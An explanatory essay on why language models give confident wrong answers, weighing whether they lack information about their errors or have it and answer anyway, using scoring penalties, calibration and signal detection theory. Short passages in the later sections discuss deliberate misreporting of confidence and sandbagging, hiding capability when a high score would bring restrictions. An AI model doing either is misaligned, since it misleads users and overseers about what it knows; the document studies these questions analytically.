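# Testing whether AI models do not know their limits or know them and do not say so, by changing the incentives

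## Two explanations of a confident wrong answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also make false statements just as fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

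ChatGPT's answer has two possible explanations. Perhaps nothing in the model marked the answer as doubtful, and it produced "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" by the same process, and with the same internal signs of reliability, as the correct expansion of a familiar abbreviation such as NASA. Or perhaps the model did contain information that the answer was probably wrong, but gave it anyway because its training had favoured answering over admitting doubt. The user sees the same words in either case, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model needs to get better at estimating whether its own answers are right. In the second, it already has that information and needs a reason, or a way, to act on it.

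A similar question arises in medicine with anosognosia, a condition in which patients are unaware of their own deficit. A patient with a paralysed arm, for example, may insist that it moves normally. Researchers have used incentives to test whether such patients do not know about the deficit or know about it and do not say so.

### How training leads to guesses

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

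The training text is not labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. This works very well for spelling and closing brackets, which follow rules, but a stranger's birthday is arbitrary, so a model cannot work it out if the date was not in its training text.

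Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They compare writing a correct answer with a task that looks easier, sorting candidate answers into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for sorting by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it enough probability. Under their assumptions, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. When nothing in the data distinguishes the right birthday from the 364 wrong dates, the model can't sort them reliably, so it also makes errors when it writes. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate in writing is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely make errors on country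 capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

In the second stage, developers train the model further on graded answers. The model answers prompts, and a person, another model or a checking program grades the answers. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make answers like the highly graded ones more probable. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It can also teach the model when to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers, so a model that abstains on 30 questions out of 100 has a coverage of 70%. Further training can reduce hallucination substantially, but it can also teach the model to guess if guesses earn better grades than abstentions.

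Suppose someone asks a pretrained model for a birthday that its training text never mentioned. A sensible model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But to answer, it has to pick one date, and it states "10 September" in the same form it would use for Einstein's birthday, so the answer doesn't show the uncertainty that was present in the probabilities. OpenAI describes something similar with a widely used chatbot, which gave three different birthdays for Kalai and three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. Asking again revealed a spread that a single answer would have hidden. However, detecting uncertainty by repeating a question does not show that the model itself can use it.

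### Calibration, discrimination and three measures of confidence

To test whether a model has information about its own errors, researchers attach a confidence level to each answer and compare these levels with the results, looking for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the confidence levels match the actual rates of being right. Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Discrimination is how well the confidence levels rank right answers above wrong ones. A common score for it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

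Imagine three models that each answer ten questions and get five right.

| Model | Confidence in its five right answers | Confidence in its five wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% in all five | 50% in all five | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 99% in all five | 90% in all five | No | 1.0 |
| C | 80% in four, 20% in one | 80% in one, 20% in four | Yes | 0.8 |

Model A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its 50% confidence matches its record but doesn't help identify which answers to withhold. Model B is badly calibrated, since it is never right when its confidence is 90%, but its confidence levels perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose all three models are told to answer only when they are at least 75% sure. Model A declines every question. Model C answers five and gets four right. Model B answers all ten and gets five wrong, as we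 would expect from a model that does not know its limits, even though its confidence levels contain more information about its errors than those of the other two. Raising the cut-off to 95% would remove all of Model B's errors.

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements, and its self-assessments may not be useful. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer a confidence of 0%, and have no calibration error.

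The confidence levels themselves can come from three places, and studies differ in which they use:

- The probability given to the answer, which comes from the token probabilities described above. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, and it can mislead when an answer has many possible wordings, because the probability then divides among them.
- The probability given to "true", often written P(true). The experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off how much probability the model places on "true".
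- Stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model reports in words or numbers, as in "I am 80% sure".

These three measures can disagree. A model might give "10 September" a probability of 1 in 365, put 30% on "true" when the experimenter asks whether that date is correct, and report that it is 90% sure. Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to collect, but it is text, so further training can shape it just as it shapes the answers.

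There is some reason to expect the first measure to carry information, at least at the end of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the texts it rates as likely, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, so training should tend to remove the error. But the property they derive is weak, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it without having learned anything, much as Model A is calibrated without being informative.

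### Why a score can reward guessing whatever the model believes

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring. If a model believes its best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, whether the model is 99% sure or is picking a birthday at random.

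Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. The model answers the question twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. GPT-5's scores imply that, with a prompt that did not mention scoring, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and only a seventh of the right ones, so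 comparing GPT-5's own answers must have revealed a good deal about which were wrong. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 had any of that information available when it wrote a single answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that developers use scores from such evaluations to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so the models they release also favor guessing. The mathematics of the scoring is beyond dispute, but this last step is a plausible inference about how companies behave. Some scoreboards have since begun to change. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, gave avoiding hallucination a 5% weight in its main index, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions.

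A model's failure to abstain is therefore weak evidence that it does not know its limits. A student who leaves no blanks in an exam without negative marking may still know which answers were guesses. If training has rewarded a model in the same way, the model will answer whether or not it contains any sign that the answer is wrong. Its guessing is not enough to establish that the sign is absent, though this argument does not establish that it is present either. Because of this argument, Kalai and colleagues tested what models do when the prompt states a penalty for errors.

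### How often leading models guess

The problem has not gone away with stronger models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without web search or other tools. The original prompt told the model to be clear if it did not know the answer, and added that this was better than getting it wrong. It did not say how much better. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

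hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* documents the current version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy and keeps this formula.

Rates differ greatly between leading models. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

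A model with a high rate can still be more knowledgeable about the subject matter than a model with a low one. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with its rate of 50%, this implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly, 58%, but gave less than a third as many wrong answers, about 5%.

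Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer, but the formula counts wrong answers, and a wrong answer need not be a guess. Two imaginary models could each fail to get 100 questions right, answering 55 of them wrongly and abstaining on 45, which gives both a hallucination rate of 55%. The first had 90% confidence in all 55 wrong answers, as high as in its correct ones, so its confidence gave no sign that they were wrong. The second had only 20% confidence in each wrong answer, but training had left it with a decision rule (whatever turns confidence into answering or abstaining) under which it answers whenever its confidence is above 10%. The first model fits the explanation that a model does not know its limits, and the second fits the explanation that it knows them and answers anyway.

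A low hallucination rate is also ambiguous. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could mean that it is good at detecting which of its answers are wrong, or that it abstains often in general, even on questions it would have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy 10 points higher and a higher hallucination rate. This would fit with Google having made the model more willing to answer, though Carbon's higher accuracy may simply reflect greater knowledge.

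Changes over time are a little more informative. On the earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Greater caution alone cannot explain the rise in accuracy, because abstaining more often can lose correct answers but cannot add any. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have got better at answering the questions. The two figures don't show whether it also got better at recognising its errors or only became readier to abstain, because they compare different models under one set of instructions and include no measure of either model's confidence.

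## What "unable" and "unwilling" mean for a language model

A model such as GPT-6 Astra could "know" its limits in several senses. It could contain a sign that its answer is wrong without that sign ever influencing the reply. Or it could report doubt whenever someone asks about its confidence and still answer every question. Psychologists and philosophers have dealt with similar puzzles in people, infants and chimpanzees, and two of their distinctions are useful here.

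### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when expressing that knowledge (its performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" but made a mistake because of something like a lapse of attention. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

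To find out which kind of failure they are looking at, psychologists remove a possible obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. The same method gave the opposite result with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. This isn't proof, since a chimpanzee might still succeed on an even more accommodating test.

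Distinguishing "unable" from "unwilling" in a language model seems to assume that the model has knowledge in the human sense. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this assumption by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely actual behaviour meets it. They complain that researchers often point out that a model can score well without being competent, but seldom consider that a competent model can score badly. An animal can fail the mirror test, in which it has to notice a mark on its own body, because it has no motivation to remove the mark. Similarly, a network can contain one mechanism that solves a problem and another that interferes with the first.

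A model sometimes fails a test because of the test's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot reply in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. Self-assessment would fit this distinction poorly, because a model's report of its own confidence is already a performance.

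The distinction can also make it too easy to excuse failure, since "ideal conditions" may include a lot of help. If a prompt mentions that hardly anyone has heard of a chemist, and the model then declines to give the chemist's birthday, the prompt may have supplied the information the test was meant to detect. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, require that success not be a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

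### Having information and having access to it

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who makes a move without noticing that it allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the whole board, so they have all the facts they need to notice it. Schwarz calls the problem "one of access, not ignorance".

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, argue that to explain what people do, we need to say both what information they have and under what conditions they can access it. Someone stuck on a word puzzle may know the word that solves it but be unable to produce it. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a mental state as an "access table", which lists the information available for each purpose. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, extend the idea to degrees of confidence, so that one mind has several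 sets of probabilities, each tied to a particular kind of choice.

This helps with the earlier example, in which three measures of a model's confidence in the date "10 September" gave 1 in 365, 30% and 90%. These figures may be three entries in an access table, in which case there is no single answer to how sure the model really is. Schwarz finds accounts of this type promising but still crude, and they are probably cruder for a neural network than for a person.

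Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, says that a person has access to information if it is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. In the fuller definition that Stoljar discusses in *In Praise of Poise*, the information has to be "poised" for these uses, meaning that the person is disposed to use it in these ways but need not always be doing so. Blindsight shows that access can be partial. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but guess better than chance about what is there. In a well-known example, a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block warns that this example takes some poetic licence, since such patients probably cannot make out a glass at all. Even so, information can guide a guess that an experimenter asks for without guiding what the patient does unprompted.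 A language model might show the same pattern, and saying so does not commit us to a view on whether it has experiences.

### Five conditions for an honest admission

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist, and the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. The model will admit this reliably, and for the right reason, only if five conditions hold:

1. Information: something in the model's processing differs between answers like this one and answers that are likely to be right.
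2. Access: that difference can influence the model's reports about its confidence and its choices between answering and abstaining.
3. Scale: the resulting estimate is close to 20%, rather than 90%.
4. Decision rule: whatever turns the estimate into an answer or an abstention takes account of what an error would cost.
5. Free report: nothing else favours a different reply, such as an apparent demand for a date or some advantage in looking knowledgeable.

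A model is unable to admit its limits if the chain breaks at information, access or scale. If the information is missing, no measure taken from the model will rank its right answers above its wrong ones, and only further training or an outside source can help. If access is missing, an observer with the right instruments can separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model's own words and choices do not. If only the scale is wrong, the ranking is good but the confidence numbers are off, as with Model B, which was 90% confident even in its wrong answers. A simple outside correction would fix Model B's numbers, but it still counts as unable because a larger penalty for errors would not give it that correction.

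Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)L. This is above zero when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L), called the threshold, *t*. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should guess the chemist's birthday. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and about 91% with a penalty of 10, so the model should abstain in both cases.

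Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also separate how a model forms confidence from the rule it uses to act on it. They describe the rule by the confidence level at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and by how sharply its behaviour changes around that level. A rule can be very sharp without depending on the stakes, for example if a model always abstains below 10% confidence, whatever the penalty.

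A model may also ignore the stakes because it cannot work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. This inability to apply the scoring rule would not show how well the model judges its own answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) checked for it in open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Two of the models appeared to apply a probability when given one in a separate probe, but their abstention on real questions barely changed with the threshold. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain why those two barely responded to the stakes.

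### Habit, obedience and deliberate misreporting

People tend to call a model unwilling when it has a usable estimate of its limits but does not admit them. At least three different things could explain this.

One explanation is a trained habit of answering. If training rewarded guesses for long enough, the model may have learned a very low threshold for answering that instructions hardly change. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews earlier findings that fit this explanation: models optimised for helpfulness seldom decline even unanswerable questions, and further training in step-by-step reasoning makes abstention worse. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe what such a habit might look like inside a model, where components that favour answering act early and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. They call this a failure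 of control rather than of knowledge. However, they studied failures on questions with no available answer, so the finding may not apply to ordinary factual errors.

Responding to a perceived demand for an answer, as a student does when told to leave nothing blank, is different because the cause lies partly in the request. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test for models that process images as well as text, hypothesizes that models treat "Does X happen?" as a factual question they must answer, rather than a question about whether they have enough evidence.

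Most tests cannot distinguish a model that answers out of habit from one that answers because it thinks it has been told to. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from medical questions and let models choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, chose it in only 38% of cases. The paper suggests that the way models learn to predict text and a bias towards following instructions may both be causes, but the result cannot separate the two. Changing the prompt might. If a model starts to abstain on its doubtful answers once the prompt states that no answer is required, it was probably answering before because it thought it had to. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried something similar by telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. This made almost no difference,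 which points towards habit in the models they tested, though telling a model to use its confidence is not quite the same as permitting it to leave a blank.

A misreport is deliberate only if the model uses its estimate of its likely error to choose the false report, and the report varies with what it would achieve. For example, a model might claim 95% confidence because low confidence would lead the user to consult someone else. If researchers could erase the model's information about its likely error, this misreport should change because it depended on that information, while a habit of answering would continue unchanged. A confident wrong answer alone is not evidence of deliberate misreporting. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a related point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, that accurate beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive just as they would help one that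 aims to tell the truth, though the two would behave quite differently. Researchers who train models to confess have deliberate misreporting most clearly in mind.

### Whether "unwilling" is the right word

We would not call the speaker who said "swimmed" unwilling to say "swam". "Unwilling" may be no more accurate for a model that is following a trained habit or doing what it appears to have been asked to do.

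The case for using "unwilling" rests on what the model would do in other conditions. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", where trying means only that its output is best explained as directed at the task. In their behavioural test, the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its reply, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If it is assessing its own answers, its confidence should change when Einstein replaces the obscure chemist, but not when the experimenter rewords the question. A model that passes this test under some prompts, but answers everything under ordinary ones, can admit its limits but usually doesn't. "Unwilling" would be a convenient name for that. The word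 also implies that a change of instructions or rewards could bring out the admission without giving the model any new information about its answers.

Against this, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system's output can look intentional even when the mechanisms behind it do not support that reading. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models have preferences at all. We can promise a model money for accurate forecasts, but it cannot receive any, and it is unclear whether it would care if it could. If a model has no preferences, it has no motive for holding back an admission. Firestone's remarks on rewards suggest a partial reply. Psychologists give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because a reward has to suit the subject. A model that is indifferent to promised money might still respond to some other incentive. The rewards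 used in training do change a model's behaviour, but they do so by changing its weights, which is not much like persuading a reluctant person.

The vocabulary is ambiguous even within a single paper. Wang and colleagues write that models "know" they might be wrong but lack the agency or strategy to act on the risk. In ordinary speech, lacking the agency to do something means being unable to do it, but others might cite the same result as an example of unwillingness.

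The functional use of "unwilling" is defensible as long as it means only that the failure occurs after the model has formed a usable estimate. Where the evidence supports them, "habit" and "obedience" are better words, because "habit" suggests changing the training and "obedience" suggests changing the request. Talk of motives should wait for evidence of deliberate misreporting. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the opposite error of dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. A model could assess its own answers very well without having any motives.

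### Four hard cases

A model's internal activity might reveal its errors to an outside observer without ever affecting its output. Researchers look for such activity with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. But if nothing the model writes or chooses ever depends on that information, the model lacks access to it and is unable to admit its errors. Herrmann and Levinstein include this dependence in their standards for belief. They count an internal state as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, consistent across rewordings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to determine its output. Researchers can test for use by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

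A developer might respond by training this model to report what the probe detects. Even if this worked, it would not show that the original model could have admitted its errors. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so on their view the retrained model is a different one, and it may have gained access to the information the probe detects only through the training.

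A model that admits doubt when asked but never abstains is harder to classify, and real models come close to it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-nano questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers, so that answering would raise the expected score only above about 91% confidence. The model's average stated confidence was 51%, but its choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence in only 19% of cases. Its stated confidence was also much too high, but that cannot explain why it answered, because even the inflated figures were usually too low to justify answering. The decision rule seems to be at fault. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the stated figure may not capture the model's underlying estimate, which may fit its choices better. The model would then have one level of confidence for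 reports and another for decisions, and its failure would be closer to inability.

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero, but it may know nothing about which of its answers would be right. Model A, which declined every question at a threshold of 75%, could not tell its good answers from its bad ones. A second model might tell them apart perfectly and still decline every question because training had made it extremely cautious. An evaluator can distinguish the two only by lowering the threshold or asking for their confidence. Abstaining does not show that either model can spot a particular error, because both reply "I don't know" whether or not the answer would have been wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a milder case, in which one line of instructions increased abstention but did not make it follow the stated threshold.

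Finally, a model can underclaim. Suppose it says it is 30% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time. This is as inaccurate as overclaiming by the same amount, even though it looks modest. The model's confidence scale may be wrong, training may have given it a habit of modesty, or it may be concealing what it can do, which safety researchers call sandbagging. If the model is meant to answer only when it is at least 50% sure, it would decline in all three cases. If wrong answers carry no penalty, even 30% confidence justifies an answer, so a model whose only fault is its scale should start answering, while one with a fixed habit of declining should still decline. Concealment should depend on what the model stands to gain, and might appear only when the model is told in the prompt that a high score will lead to restrictions.

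## How changing the stakes can separate the explanations, and what each outcome implies

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model no new facts about the little-known chemist. If the model has no internal sign that the date it gives may be wrong, a larger penalty cannot create one. The model may answer as often as before or become more cautious, but the answers it withholds will be no more likely to be wrong than the ones it gives. If the model does have a usable sign of error, the penalty gives it a reason to act on that sign, and it should withhold mostly wrong answers.

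### When answering pays

Under the earlier scoring, where a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold *t* = L/(1 + L). Equivalently, the odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), must be greater than L, so with a penalty of 9 they must be better than 9 to 1. Wang and colleagues also calculate that a bad decision lowers the expected score by (1 + L) times the distance between *p* and *t*. Answering a question with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1, and 5 points with a penalty of 9. Bad decisions close to the threshold lose few points, so a good test needs questions that lie well away from it.

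An experimenter can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of *t* for abstaining is equivalent to some penalty L for errors. For example, a reward of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts the reward version to the penalty version. In the example, the right answer stays at 1, the abstention goes from 0.75 to 0, and the wrong answer goes from 0 to −3. Because the same formula applies to every score, the best decision on each question stays the same. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their main experiment because they found it simpler to understand. A model that only maximizes its expected score should treat the two versions identically, but one that reacts to the word "penalty" might not.

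C. K. Chow derived the rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), long before language models. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of it in which an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of *c*. The system should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. An abstention worth *t* falls short of a right answer by 1 − *t*, so *c* equals 1 − *t*, and a penalty of 3 corresponds to a *c* of 0.25.

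*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system needs to determine only whether its probability of being correct is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A language model could therefore apply the rule to a stated penalty without being able to report an accurate percentage. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, so an overconfident model can score badly even if it follows the rule perfectly.

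### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 40% on each of another 30, and 10% on each of the last 30. If it answers everything, it will get 38 + 12 + 3 = 53 right and 47 wrong on average. The experimenter states a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9, as Kalai and colleagues did, which gives thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The table shows the expected scores of four models that would all get the same 53 questions right if they answered everything.

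| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its chances and follows the stakes | 53 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Always answers | 53 | 6 | −88 | −370 |
| Follows the stakes, but believes every answer has a 53% chance | 53 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything at L = 0, then 40 questions picked at random | 53 | 2 | −35 | −148 |

The informed model answers every question when errors carry no penalty. Once errors are penalized, it answers only the 40 easy questions, getting 38 right and 2 wrong, so each extra point of penalty lowers its score by just 2 points.

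The model that always answers scores −370, whether it knows its chances of being right but never uses that knowledge or cannot tell which questions are hard.

Like Model A, the third model is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination of only 0.5, compared with 0.89 for the informed model. The third model's confidence is 53% on every question, so when the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, it goes from answering everything to declining everything. The informed model's abstention rate rises only to 60%. A researcher who measured only abstention would wrongly conclude that the third model was more aware of its limits.

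The random model answers exactly as many questions as the informed model at every penalty. But the informed model's 60 abstentions prevent 45 errors and give up 15 right answers, whereas the random model's 60 prevent about 28 errors and give up about 32 right answers. Rising abstention therefore shows only that a model is sensitive to the stakes. To tell whether it knows anything about its own errors, researchers have to look at which questions it declines.

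Researchers can measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline by comparing its choices with an equal number selected another way. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* takes the questions a model declined and the same number with the lowest confidence on another measure, such as P(true), then compares how many in each set the model would have answered correctly. Because the sets are the same size, a model does not appear better at choosing merely because it declines more questions.

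The informed model's abstention doesn't change between L = 1 and L = 9, because none of its questions has a chance between 50% and 90% of being answered correctly. So a model can follow the stakes perfectly and still abstain at the same rate under different penalties. A model that always declined below 50%, whatever the penalty, would match the informed model in the last three columns and differ only in the first, where it would score 38 instead of 53. An experiment therefore needs a condition without a penalty, as well as penalties that put thresholds on both sides of many of the model's confidence levels.

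The total score is less useful than it looks. It equals

number of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

so it is positive only if the model's accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. With a penalty of 3, the informed model gets 40 × (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 32. All four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means they answered too many questions for their level of accuracy. A negative score alone cannot distinguish a model that can't spot its weak answers from one that spots them and gives them anyway.

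### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell signal from noise (*sensitivity*) from the amount of evidence they need before saying yes (the *criterion*). In wartime, a sentry may raise the alarm at a faint noise that he would ignore in peacetime. His hearing is no better, but he needs less evidence before he acts.

Both can be estimated from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is how often the observer says yes when there is a signal, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often the observer says yes when there is none. In the simplest version of the theory,

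sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve.

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) distinguishes judgments about the world from judgments about one's own judgments, which it calls type 2. Deciding whether to give an answer is a type 2 judgment. The "signal" is that the answer is right, a hit is giving a right answer, and a false alarm is giving a wrong one. With a penalty of 1, the informed model in the example has a hit rate of 72% (38 of 53) and a false-alarm rate of 4% (2 of 47), so its d′ is about 2.3. The random model has 40% for both, so its d′ is zero. The model that always answers has 100% for both, and its d′ is undefined because z is infinite at 100%. Its criterion is so low that we can't infer its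 sensitivity from its behavior. Changing the stakes is an attempt to move the criterion to where sensitivity can be measured.

In signal detection theory, payoffs affect only the criterion. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula for an ideal observer's criterion, which depends on how common each case is and what each response would gain or lose. By this formula, a model facing a penalty L should answer when the evidence favours "right" over "wrong" by a factor of more than L × (number wrong/number right). In the example, this threshold is 0.9 at L = 1 and 8 at L = 9. The easy questions make up 72% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 17, so the model should answer them at both penalties. The ratio for the middle group is only 0.6, so the model should decline those questions at both. Changing the penalty does not affect these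 ratios.

Maniscalco and colleagues show that the criterion that earns the most reward can be the same as a fixed accuracy threshold. In one of their examples, correctly marking an error as low-confidence earns 5.37 times as much as correctly marking a right answer as high-confidence. The best policy is then to report high confidence only when the answer is at least 84.3% likely to be right (5.37/6.37 = 0.843).

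*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) attributes hallucination either to missing knowledge or to a criterion that lets too many answers through. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a difference in criterion between two small models tested on when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost identical, at 0.65 and 0.64. Yet they would need opposite corrections, because gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

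The same analysis can show what changed between two generations of a model, which the hallucination rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could not. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted towards acting. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the criterion also shifted towards acting, but d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, so the newer model was better at telling tasks it should act on from tasks it should not.

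The evidence so far suggests that a prompt can move a language model's criterion while leaving its sensitivity approximately unchanged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers left enough room to measure both quantities properly, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and the sensitivity in only 3. However, the prompts changed the stated share of AI texts, not the payoffs.

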